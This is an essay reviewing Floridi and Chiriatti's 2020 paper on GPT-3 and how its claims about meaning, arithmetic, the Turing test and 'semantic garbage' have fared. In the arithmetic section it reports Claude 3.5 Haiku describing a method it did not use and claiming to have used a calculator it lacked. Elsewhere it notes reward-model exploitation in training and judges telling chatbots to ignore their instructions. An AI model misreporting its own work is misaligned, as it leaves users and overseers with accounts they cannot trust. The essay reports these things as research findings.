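# Floridi and Chiriatti's 2020 verdict on GPT-3 and how it has held up

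## What the 2020 paper claimed and how it was received

*GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* is a fourteen-page commentary that Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in November 2020. It is about GPT-3, a text-generating program that the AI laboratory OpenAI had opened to testers that June. Floridi and Chiriatti asked the program a mathematical, a semantic and an ethical question, found the results poor, and concluded that GPT-3 handles words without understanding them. They wrote that reading it as the beginning of general AI (AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) was "uninformed science fiction".

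Floridi is a philosopher who works on information and digital ethics. He was at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute when the paper came out, and later moved to Yale and Bologna. Chiriatti is a technologist who was then at IBM Italy, where he led university programmes and was chief technology officer for blockchain and digital currencies.

### What GPT-3 was

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word or word fragment comes next. GPT-3, the third in OpenAI's series, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The first model, in 2018, had 110 million, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million. The user types a prompt, and the program continues it with a completion, which it writes one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every fragment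 that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Nothing in this procedure marks the prompt as a request. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, more questions or a paragraph of a novel, and GPT-3 could produce any of these. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues from July 2020, includes an illustration by Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI. In it, GPT-3 continues with the views of whichever character the prompt introduces, whether a Sarah who likes science or a Bob who thinks science is nonsense.

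People who wanted straight answers therefore had to arrange the prompt so that an answer was the likely continuation, for instance by putting a few worked examples first. OpenAI later made much of this work unnecessary through instruction tuning, which is further training, often on human ratings, that makes a model answer requests rather than merely continue text. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of the whole model family, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) describe this as a change from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". The extra training was also meant to reduce bias and unsafe output, according to *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. The GPT-3 that Floridi and Chiriatti tried had none of this training, which matters a good deal for two of their three tests.

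### Reversible and irreversible questions

The paper opens by comparing Ambrogio, a robotic lawnmower, with Alice, a person. They differ in body, in what goes on inside them and in how they act, but nobody can tell with full certainty from the mown lawn which of them mowed it. Floridi and Chiriatti call such a process irreversible, a term they take from computing. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is reversible because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An exclusive-or gate, which takes two inputs and gives 1 when they differ, is irreversible because an output of 1 doesn't show which input was the 1.

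Floridi and Chiriatti divide questions in the same way. They call a question reversible if its answer can reveal whether a human or a machine gave it, and irreversible otherwise. They class sums, factual questions such as the capital of France, and yes-or-no questions such as whether one likes ice cream as irreversible. Even a wrong answer to these does not reveal its source. Semantic questions, as they call them, may reveal a machine because they require a grasp of meaning and context, and perhaps some experience of the thing in question. Their two examples are how many feet fit in a shoe and what sorts of things one can do with a shoe.

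The distinction is meant to sharpen the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. Floridi had been a judge at a 2014 contest after which some people announced, wrongly in his view, that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. A BBC journalist there asked whether the other party believed in God and whether it liked ice cream. Floridi complains that a machine could get through questions like those by tossing coins, and he therefore blames the human judge for the failure.

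### The three tests

To test GPT-3's mathematics, Floridi and Chiriatti asked it to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly answered "6". When they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000, it answered "50000" instead of 60000. They remark that anyone tempted to use it for sums would do better with the free app on a mobile phone. By the paper's own classification, the second equation is an irreversible question, so the wrong answer shows that GPT-3 was bad at the sum but does not reveal that it was a machine.

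The paper uses a semantic test to expose GPT-3's limits. The prompt was "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", and the output was a short scene between a man and a boy. The paper prints it as an image, and *Imitating Imitation*, a critical response from 2021, transcribes it. The boy does not know, the man tells him ten, the boy asks how many inches are in a yard, the man says ten again, and the boy wonders aloud why anyone is asking him about feet and shoes. Floridi and Chiriatti considered this "irrelevant bits of language". Critics have since argued that the wording and punctuation of the prompt invited a story.

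For the ethical test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 what it thinks about black people. It continued the question as a kind of reported interview, in which a man says that he has no problem with black people and just does not want to be around them. He adds that he has used racial slurs and that this was no big deal, because he grew up hearing them. Floridi and Chiriatti joke, sadly by their own account, that GPT-3 had passed a "racist Turing Test". They report that GPT-3 seemed to endorse stereotypes regularly in further prompts, but they give no counts and did not test for gender bias.

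Floridi and Chiriatti began with what GPT-3 does best, which is continuing a text. They gave it the first sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel, and the first four lines of a Dante sonnet in Italian, and its continuations impressed them. They wrote that GPT-3 writes better than many people, though some readers remember only the paper's "science fiction" remark.

### Four claims and two provisos

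The verdict bundles together four claims that rest on different evidence and can fail separately.

Floridi and Chiriatti's claim that GPT-3 fails the three tests is about one system in 2020. Calling this a failure is odd, since they also write that GPT-3 "is not designed to pass any of them".

Floridi and Chiriatti explain the failure by saying that GPT-3 has "only a syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words." They claim that it can handle the form and arrangement of symbols (syntax) but has no capacity for what the symbols mean (semantics). They support this partly with the shoe output and partly with a description of the mechanism, in which GPT-3 produces text that is a good statistical fit to the prompt, with no training on which continuation would be true.

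Floridi and Chiriatti's claim that GPT-3 is not the beginning of general AI is about where the technology leads. Three bad answers from one model cannot support that claim alone, because a successor might give better ones. It must therefore rest on their claim about syntax, and on the assumption that more statistical association is still only statistical association. They never state this step, and go from the three tests to the conclusion that GPT-3 is about as intelligent as an old typewriter.

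The forecast that cheap machine-generated text will have large consequences does not depend on the paper's other three claims, because a program can produce vast amounts of text just as easily whether or not it understands any of it.

Floridi's idea of decoupling, which he had been developing for some years, connects these. He thinks engineers are separating the ability to solve a problem from any need to be intelligent in solving it. A sonnet by GPT-3 is like Ambrogio's lawn in that the result may equal a human's, but we can't tell from it how it was produced. On this view, machine performance can keep improving without any intelligence.

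The paper therefore sets no limit on how well machines might perform, and a later model that correctly answers how many feet fit in a shoe does not contradict it. Floridi and Chiriatti write that semantic questions give machines away "at least until now", and they call that qualification essential. They expect that such questions may one day stop working, as people arrange more and more of the world around what computers can do. They also object to "what computers cannot do" as a title for work on AI, and they call what decoupling can achieve "an entirely open question".

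The other proviso is that Floridi and Chiriatti treat passing the Turing test as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. On this view, a machine that fails is not intelligent, but one that passes may not be intelligent either.

This protects the verdict from later test results, but it also makes the tests one-sided. If passing proves nothing, a bad answer supports the claim that a model lacks understanding, but no answer can count against it. Once models stop giving bad answers, that support is gone too. The claim about syntax then rests on the description of how such a model works, and whether that is enough is a philosophical question that no list of prompts will settle.

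### Citations and uses

The paper has had a very large readership for a short commentary. Scinapse's undated record lists 1,131 citations, though such counts depend on the index. Rankless' *Luciano Floridi*, a profile page that draws on the open database OpenAlex, warns of incomplete records, differences in journal coverage, and delays in updating. It lists 51,900 total citations for Floridi but only 23,000 "indexed" ones, which are citations from papers in the index that have themselves been cited.

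The paper has been cited more than a thousand times, but the count does not show what people cite it for. In the handful of examples examined here, which are too few to represent the rest, they cite it for quite different purposes, and seldom for its argument about reversibility.

Afridi and colleagues, whose title and subtitle echo those of the 2020 paper, place that paper among the works they use to frame broad concepts rather than those that analyse a particular model. They cite it for the effect of GPT models on debates about safety and oversight, and for the point behind its forecast, that GPT-3 mattered because it could produce persuasive, humanlike text in bulk, not because it was intelligent.

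Floridi himself cites the 2020 paper as evidence that language models malfunction. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) lists it with half a dozen other works after a sentence on how these models invent references, get facts wrong, miss trivial inferences and struggle with simple mathematics. By then he was writing about ChatGPT, and he still held that such systems "do not think, reason or understand". In a separate essay on fears of superintelligent machines, he cites the 2020 paper for a broader point, that machines are still just machines while the press reports otherwise.

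Popular writers took up the typewriter image more than the reasoning. Zona-M's *What you want to know about GPT-3* (2021), a summary for general readers, opens by saying that typewriters which write by themselves are still typewriters. Most of those who engaged with reversibility were critics. *Imitating Imitation* gives it a section and calls it a red herring, and critics writing in *Minds and Machines* in 2022 recast it as a matter of degree, in which a question is more revealing the more its answers tend to differ between humans and machines.

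### David Chalmers and the "hints of general intelligence"

Floridi and Chiriatti were responding to excitement about GPT-3, which some philosophers shared. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, wrote one of the nine essays that Zimmermann and colleagues published in July 2020. Floridi and Chiriatti's November paper cites the collection in a footnote. Chalmers thought GPT-3 contained no major new technology but was still one of the most important AI systems ever produced. He wrote that it was "showing hints of general intelligence".

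His reason was GPT-3's breadth. Earlier systems had done well at single games or tasks, but GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, write computer programs from informal instructions, and play chess and Go, though not especially well. He gives the example of a letter puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had spent years on Copycat, a program that solved such puzzles. When she tried them on GPT-3, it did reasonably well with no special preparation, answering iijjll to this one, though Copycat was still better.

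Chalmers agreed with Floridi and Chiriatti about the training, which he called mindless, a mere analysis of the statistics of language, but he disagreed about what it could produce. He argued that a system needs some of the capacities that make up general intelligence to predict text really well, so mindless training might produce them. Floridi and Chiriatti have no reply to this in the 2020 paper, because they assume that the statistical method settles what kind of system results.

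Chalmers hedged a good deal, and his disagreement with Floridi and Chiriatti is smaller than the two slogans suggest. He thought GPT-3 was closer to passing the Turing test than any earlier system, though not necessarily close, and that human-level AI was probably still decades away. He was inclined to grant GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence if behaviour is the measure, but Floridi and Chiriatti reject that measure. He was undecided about whether GPT-3 understood anything, since it never connected its words to perception or action, and he suspected that the concept of understanding would have to be split into several. The main disagreement was about where the technology was heading. Chalmers wrote that "the point is not so much GPT-3 but where it is going", a question that three prompts to a single model could not answer.

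### The forecast of "semantic garbage"

The critics mostly agree with the last part of the paper, which discusses consequences. *Imitating Imitation* rejects the paper's reading of all three tests but calls its discussion of harms compelling.

Once anyone can easily produce passable text, its cost falls to almost nothing and the amount of it grows rapidly, as happened with plastic objects. Floridi and Chiriatti expected "an immense spread of semantic garbage", from cheap novels to countless articles in predatory journals, which take authors' fees and publish with little or no review. They also expected more clickbait and more credible disinformation, tailored to each reader's tastes. Writers would have less traditional work, and those who remained would replace cut and paste with "prompt & collate", which meant writing good prompts, choosing among the outputs and stitching them together.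 Readers would no longer know whether a person had written what they read, and often would not mind. Floridi and Chiriatti also worried that so much text would strain the world's storage. This looks like the weakest of their predictions, because text takes up so little room compared with video.

Some of these predictions have turned out in ways Floridi and Chiriatti did not foresee. Prompt-writing did become a skill, but instruction tuning then made it much less of a specialist one. Afridi and colleagues credit that change with opening the models to people who knew little about prompt design. Their review also reports that OpenAI came to list persuasion among the risks of GPT-4o, its 2024 model that also handles speech and images. The listing is evidence of concern about disinformation, but it doesn't measure how much machine-written propaganda has changed anyone's mind.

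*Imitating Imitation* also worries about believable text with no basis in fact, and names fake research data and reports as a danger. The word "garbage" rather hides this problem, because such text is harder to deal with than obvious rubbish, which a reader can throw away. In 2026, Afridi and colleagues still count hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods fluently, among the limitations that have persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

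The critics who wrote in *Minds and Machines* in 2022 also praised the paper's account of the social dangers, and they offered a reason to expect language models to produce believable but unfounded text. Training rewards a model for plausible continuations, which need not be true. They argued that people are poorly equipped to tell the difference, so large quantities of plausible text could degrade the information everyone relies on. In their view, journalists, translators and civil servants who use the tools in good faith could cause this damage, as could predatory publishers and propagandists.

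## The shoe question and the Turing test

The shoe question matters a great deal to the 2020 paper because it is the only prompt that tests whether GPT-3 can handle meaning. As C. J. Blunt points out in *Imitating Imitation*, the prompt was mistyped, beginning in lower case and ending in a closing quotation mark with no opening one. On the web, a line that ends this way usually belongs to a story, a dialogue or a news report. GPT-3 only continued text, so it wrote what tends to follow a line of speech, which is another character's reply.

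### Reruns of the shoe question

Blunt had no access to GPT-3 and tried the prompt on GPT-2 instead. With the stray mark in the prompt, the first two outputs were scenes with dialogue, one apparently set in a shoe shop. Without the mark, GPT-2 wrote less dialogue and more about foot length and tight shoes. When Blunt put the question between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", GPT-2 answered "One" and attributed it to the essayist H. L. Mencken.

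A few outputs from a different model can only illustrate the problem. Critics writing in *Minds and Machines* in 2022 went further and examined the probabilities that GPT-3 itself gave to possible continuations. After the bare question, GPT-3 produced irrelevant text, much as it had for Floridi and Chiriatti. After a prompt that invited an answer, "one" became the most likely continuation. The critics compare using the bare prompt to a psychologist searching the internet for her question and recording whatever words come next as her subject's reply.

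Blunt also complains that Floridi and Chiriatti do not report the model's temperature, how many times they ran the prompt, or which answer they would have accepted. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. At zero it always picks the most likely word, which favours plain answers, and at high settings its output drifts off topic. Without the number of runs, readers cannot tell whether the printed scene was the best output, the worst or the only one. The obvious answer to the shoe question is "one", but a foot is also a unit of length, and Blunt reports owning a cat that has fitted all four feet into one shoe.

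The number of runs matters because a single output is weak evidence of what GPT-3 usually does. The model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,257 text fragments, and the 2022 critics calculate that its possible outputs outnumber the atoms in the universe once they are 18 fragments long, so any single output is very improbable.

GPT-3 was still an unreliable source of answers. If a tester has to reword a question until the right answer appears, the model has evidently stored some link between shoes and single feet, but an ordinary user can't rely on getting that answer. After the reruns, the reply about the man and the boy no longer supports the conclusion that GPT-3 had no semantic ability at all.

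### Training a model to answer

OpenAI dealt with the problem through instruction tuning. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues began by having people write good responses to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This is still next-word prediction, but on text in which an answer always follows a request. After one pass through these examples the model began to overfit: its predictions on examples it hadn't seen got worse. The researchers nevertheless found that further passes raised people's ratings of its responses.

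Next, they showed people several outputs for the same prompt and recorded their preferences. They used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score and learns to score preferred responses above rejected ones.

Finally, InstructGPT wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring responses more likely. A model trained this way can learn to exploit quirks in the scoring, so the researchers lowered the score more as InstructGPT's word choices moved further from those of the model from the first step.

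Human evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This was probably because the smaller model did what people asked, which GPT-3 failed to do with the shoe question. It is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than a model over a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues add that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes.

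ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes its training as similar to InstructGPT's. In a 2023 editorial, Floridi wrote that ChatGPT had surpassed GPT-3 by using reinforcement learning to tune its outputs as a conversational partner, but he saw this as a new form of agency without intelligence.

### Riddles and Winograd schemas

In the same editorial, Floridi followed up the shoe question by asking ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, which is Laura. He called the reply "kindly idiotic". This is better evidence than the shoe output because the model had by then learned to treat a question as something to answer. But it tests something slightly different, since the riddle requires only a short inference from the wording and no experience of the world.

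Floridi did not expect the riddle to keep working. He corrected his own "is" to "was" when describing the reply, and compared such errors to zero-day exploits, software flaws that attackers can use only until someone patches them.

Something similar happened with Winograd schemas, which Floridi and Chiriatti cite in a footnote as an example of the open question of what machines might achieve without intelligence. Each schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by knowing how things work. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published months before theirs, reported that the model scored nearly 90% on the schemas. It also reported that almost half of them had appeared in the training data, which makes the score harder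 to interpret.

Any published trick question has this weakness, because the question and its answer soon become training text for the next model. Some failures also disappear with a better prompt. Early testers got GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions. It said, for example, that there are three bonks in a quoit. But when the prompt included a few examples of replies like "that doesn't make sense", GPT-3 often used them appropriately.

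Fixed benchmarks may reward memorisation, but a live judge can keep inventing new questions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives this as a reason for returning to Turing's test. Its results also bear on which questions expose a machine, but Floridi and Chiriatti's two-way division of questions needs some revision first.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

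Blunt's objection to reversibility starts with the claim that nobody can tell "with full certainty" who mowed the lawn. Observing a lawn or an answer never gives full certainty about its cause. By that standard, every real question is irreversible, including the one about the shoe.

A weaker reading is that only someone who understands the question can give certain answers. Blunt tested this by giving GPT-2 two unrelated questions, each with the answer "One", followed by the question about the shoe. GPT-2 answered "One", but then wrote questions of its own and gave the same answer for the number of months in a year. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the respondent is human.

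An answer can still shift the odds. Blunt concedes that "Seven" would suggest a machine, or a person messing about. The 2022 critics turned this kind of judgement into a measure, borrowing from psychometrics, the study of how to infer hidden traits from people's answers to questionnaires. Here the hidden trait is being human. If a judge starts out thinking a human and a machine equally likely, then after seeing an answer:

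P(human given answer) = P(answer given human) / [P(answer given human) + P(answer given machine)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people answer "one" to the shoe question and that raw GPT-3 does so 5% of the time. A judge who starts at even odds and sees "one" should put the chance that it came from a human at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94. If a current chatbot answers "one" 90% of the time, the same answer gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47, and the judge has learned almost nothing. How useful the question is therefore depends on the machine being tested.

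This fits Floridi and Chiriatti's expectation that semantic questions might one day stop working, but not their list of irreversible questions. A yes-or-no question can be revealing if people and machines tend to answer it differently. The critics' example is Salvador Dalí's 1957 appearance on the television programme *What's My Line?*, where a blindfolded panel had to guess his occupation. He said yes to so many questions that a panellist asked whether he was a human being.

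Factual questions can also reveal a machine, because it may answer ones that few people can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of people and 95% of chatbots can answer an obscure trivia question. If the answer is correct, there is only a 5% chance that a person gave it. The 2022 critics predicted that trivia would become a better way to identify future models than trying to make them produce nonsense, unless developers deliberately made the models forget.

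### Turing tests with recent models

Jones and Bergen first reported their experiment in 2025. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games. In a later version with 205 more participants, each game lasted 15 minutes. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

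Jones and Bergen gave some models a minimal instruction, which said that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, along with background such as recent news. They also gave other models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If judges could not spot ELIZA either, that would suggest the judges were guessing.

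| Game | System | Persona | Judges chose the machine | Judges chose the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | 27% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 44% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | 62% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | 64% |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA | – | 23% | 77% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o | no | 21% | 79% |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 | yes | 59% | 41% |
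| 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 44% |
| 15 minutes | ELIZA | – | 17% | 83% |

If judges can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they were detecting some difference but mistaking it for a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's expectations of a human better than the actual humans did.

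The judges' methods support the 2022 prediction about knowledge. A witness's not knowing something was one of the better reasons for identifying it as the person. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a standard trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

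Questions about human experience were among the least effective, even though Floridi and Chiriatti had thought that answering semantic questions might require such experience. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the training data being full of people describing what it feels like to be in love or to have the wind on one's face.

The obvious objection is that the result came from the persona, which people wrote. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it says it is AI. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen partly accepts the objection, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

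A Finnish experiment from May 2026 weakens this reservation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told a model about the experiment and asked it to write the role prompt. The prompt described a casual young Finn who hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists. ChatGPT 5.2 then played that part in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would identify it as a machine. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

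The judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in two of them. But 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, and the model had one advantage, because it was given the length of the human's answer and matched it.

Machines have done worse in other tests. Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests detected older models more than 90% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models chatted in mixed groups and judged which of the others were human. The people sometimes mistook models for humans, but human traits remained recognisable, if not unmistakable. Segersven and Henttonen recount a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This test is closer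 to what Floridi and Chiriatti had in mind, because it drew on an experience that the judges shared and the machine lacked.

### Turing's prediction and the paper's own rule

Floridi and Chiriatti wrote that "Turing's prediction was wrong." In 1950 Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. They were right about the date, since no program managed this by 2000. But Jones and Bergen's judges were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Without the persona they were right 64% of the time, still below Turing's 70%, although the undergraduates alone scored slightly above it.

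The prediction thus came true about a quarter of a century late. The 2020 paper therefore looks unfair in comparing Turing to Newton, who studied alchemy, and to Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. But Floridi and Chiriatti were also mocking Turing's belief in "true" AI, and no result in an imitation game settles whether he was right about that.

The 70% figure is a low bar. ELIZA came close to meeting it, since the Prolific judges were right about it only 73% of the time, and some who took it for a person did so because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that 70% was never Turing's standard for success. His standard came from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) quotes his question, which was whether the judge would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. Jones and Bergen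 did not run that game, so their 50% mark is a reasonable substitute for Turing's standard.

Passing the test does not qualify any of these models as intelligent under Floridi and Chiriatti's rule. Jones and Bergen nearly agree. They read the test as a measure of humanlikeness, and Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, which is not really the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

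The results are stronger evidence against the other half of the rule, that failing the test rules out intelligence. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 failed without the persona and passed with it, so the rule would disqualify the same model, with the same parameters, under one prompt but not the other. A model can also fail by saying it is a machine or by showing too much knowledge, neither of which indicates a lack of intelligence. GPT-4o scored two points below ELIZA, though it is far more capable on almost any other measure.

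## The mathematics and ethics questions

GPT-3's answer to Floridi and Chiriatti's second equation, x + 40000 = 100000, was 50000, which is wrong however one reads the prompt. It is less clear what the mistake shows. Floridi and Chiriatti attribute it to the fact that GPT-3 "works in terms of statistical patterns", but OpenAI had published much better evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic six months earlier.

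### How well GPT-3 could add and subtract

Brown and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which includes ten small arithmetic tests. For each test, they generated 2,000 random problems, wrote them as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and accepted only exact answers. They ran the tests with and without worked examples in the prompt. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) collects the scores.

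| Length of numbers | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 digits | 76.9% | 100% | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| up to 3 digits | 34.2% | 80.4% | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| up to 4 digits | 4.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| up to 5 digits | 0.65% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% |

Solving the equation requires subtracting 40000 from 100000. Floridi and Chiriatti gave GPT-3 no examples, and the closest entry in the table is 0.8%. Round numbers are probably easier than random ones, so GPT-3's chances may have been better than that, but its failure was unsurprising. In *Imitating Imitation*, Blunt complains that the test targets a weakness OpenAI had already measured, and can't tell whether Floridi and Chiriatti knew about the measurements.

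GPT-3 might have got the easier sums right by repeating answers from its training text. To check, Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain GPT-3's scores of 80% on addition and 94% on subtraction. They also noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a slip in calculation than a failure of memory.

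Blunt infers that GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic, although nobody had programmed it to calculate. The ability was fairly new. A 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right only about half the time and solved fewer than 10% of the problems on each harder test. Blunt thinks this counts against the 2020 paper's remark that GPT-3 "does not do what it is not supposed to do", at least if the remark means that the model has no abilities beyond writing text.

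This inference is reasonable, though the evidence for it has gaps. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, "a + b =" and "a plus b", so it would have missed figures in a table or a column. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, also reports that they do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that occur more often in the training text. A program that followed the rules of addition would do equally well with rare numbers. GPT-3 seems to have learned something more general than a list of answers but much less general than the method taught in schools.

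Another reason for the trouble with long numbers, according to the survey, is that a model receives text in fragments. It may receive one five-digit number as two digits followed by three, and the next as three followed by two, so the columns that a person would line up on paper don't match.

### Training, written steps and calculators

Brown and colleagues' results suggested that arithmetic would improve as models grew, but size turned out to be only one factor. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, on a set of simple additions and subtractions, and the model got every problem right. It had no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic, but Meta had trained it on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

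Writing out the steps made a larger difference on hard problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes, so it can do little calculation before an immediate answer. If it writes down intermediate results first, they become part of the text it is continuing, and it can use them in later steps.

*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes early attempts to do this with GPT-3. The researchers put four worked additions in the prompt, in some cases spelling out each digit and carry, and tested the model on numbers of up to 30 digits. They also trained another model, DeBERTa, on additions of up to five digits. It scored nearly 100% on additions of that length and 0% on longer ones, even when its training examples included the steps. Written steps evidently don't guarantee that a model learns a rule it can apply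 to longer numbers.

By 2025, reasoning before answering greatly improved language models' arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models at maximal and minimal reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition and 97.8% on multiplication with maximal reasoning, but only 76.6% and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Floridi and Chiriatti's warning about using a language model for arithmetic thus still applied five years later when the model did little reasoning before answering.

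Floridi and Chiriatti recommended the free calculator app on a mobile phone, and developers have in effect given models that app. The model writes a calculator request or a short program, and other software runs it and inserts the result into the text. This supports their practical point, because the calculator does the sum. The model still has to work out which sum to do, which is often the harder part of a problem.

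### How a model adds 36 and 59

These scores don't show what happens inside a model when it adds. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers identified "features", which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how these features affected one another.

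To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path calculated the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 resembles the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but the rest is unlike school arithmetic.

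When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their trace showed no sign of that method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. Written-out reasoning therefore calls for some caution, because it can improve an answer without accurately showing how the model reached it. In another case, the model had to find the cosine of a large number. It apparently guessed, but claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

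The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature helps to produce the answer.

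Training on the statistics of text had produced a procedure for adding, which the model applied even where the text had no plus sign. A model can therefore work by statistical patterns and also calculate. Nobody knows whether GPT-3 contained anything similar, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model does. Other models may add less systematically. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looked for general rules of addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, and did not find them.

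### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Deep Think model had achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants face six very hard problems, and about 8% of them receive gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The model solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. It worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours, whereas the previous year's silver-medal system had needed the problems in a formal language.

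Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems don't have known solutions. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with some months of work.

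In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to settle the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with part of the fluid becoming infinitely fast, and the agents proved that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the search took 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

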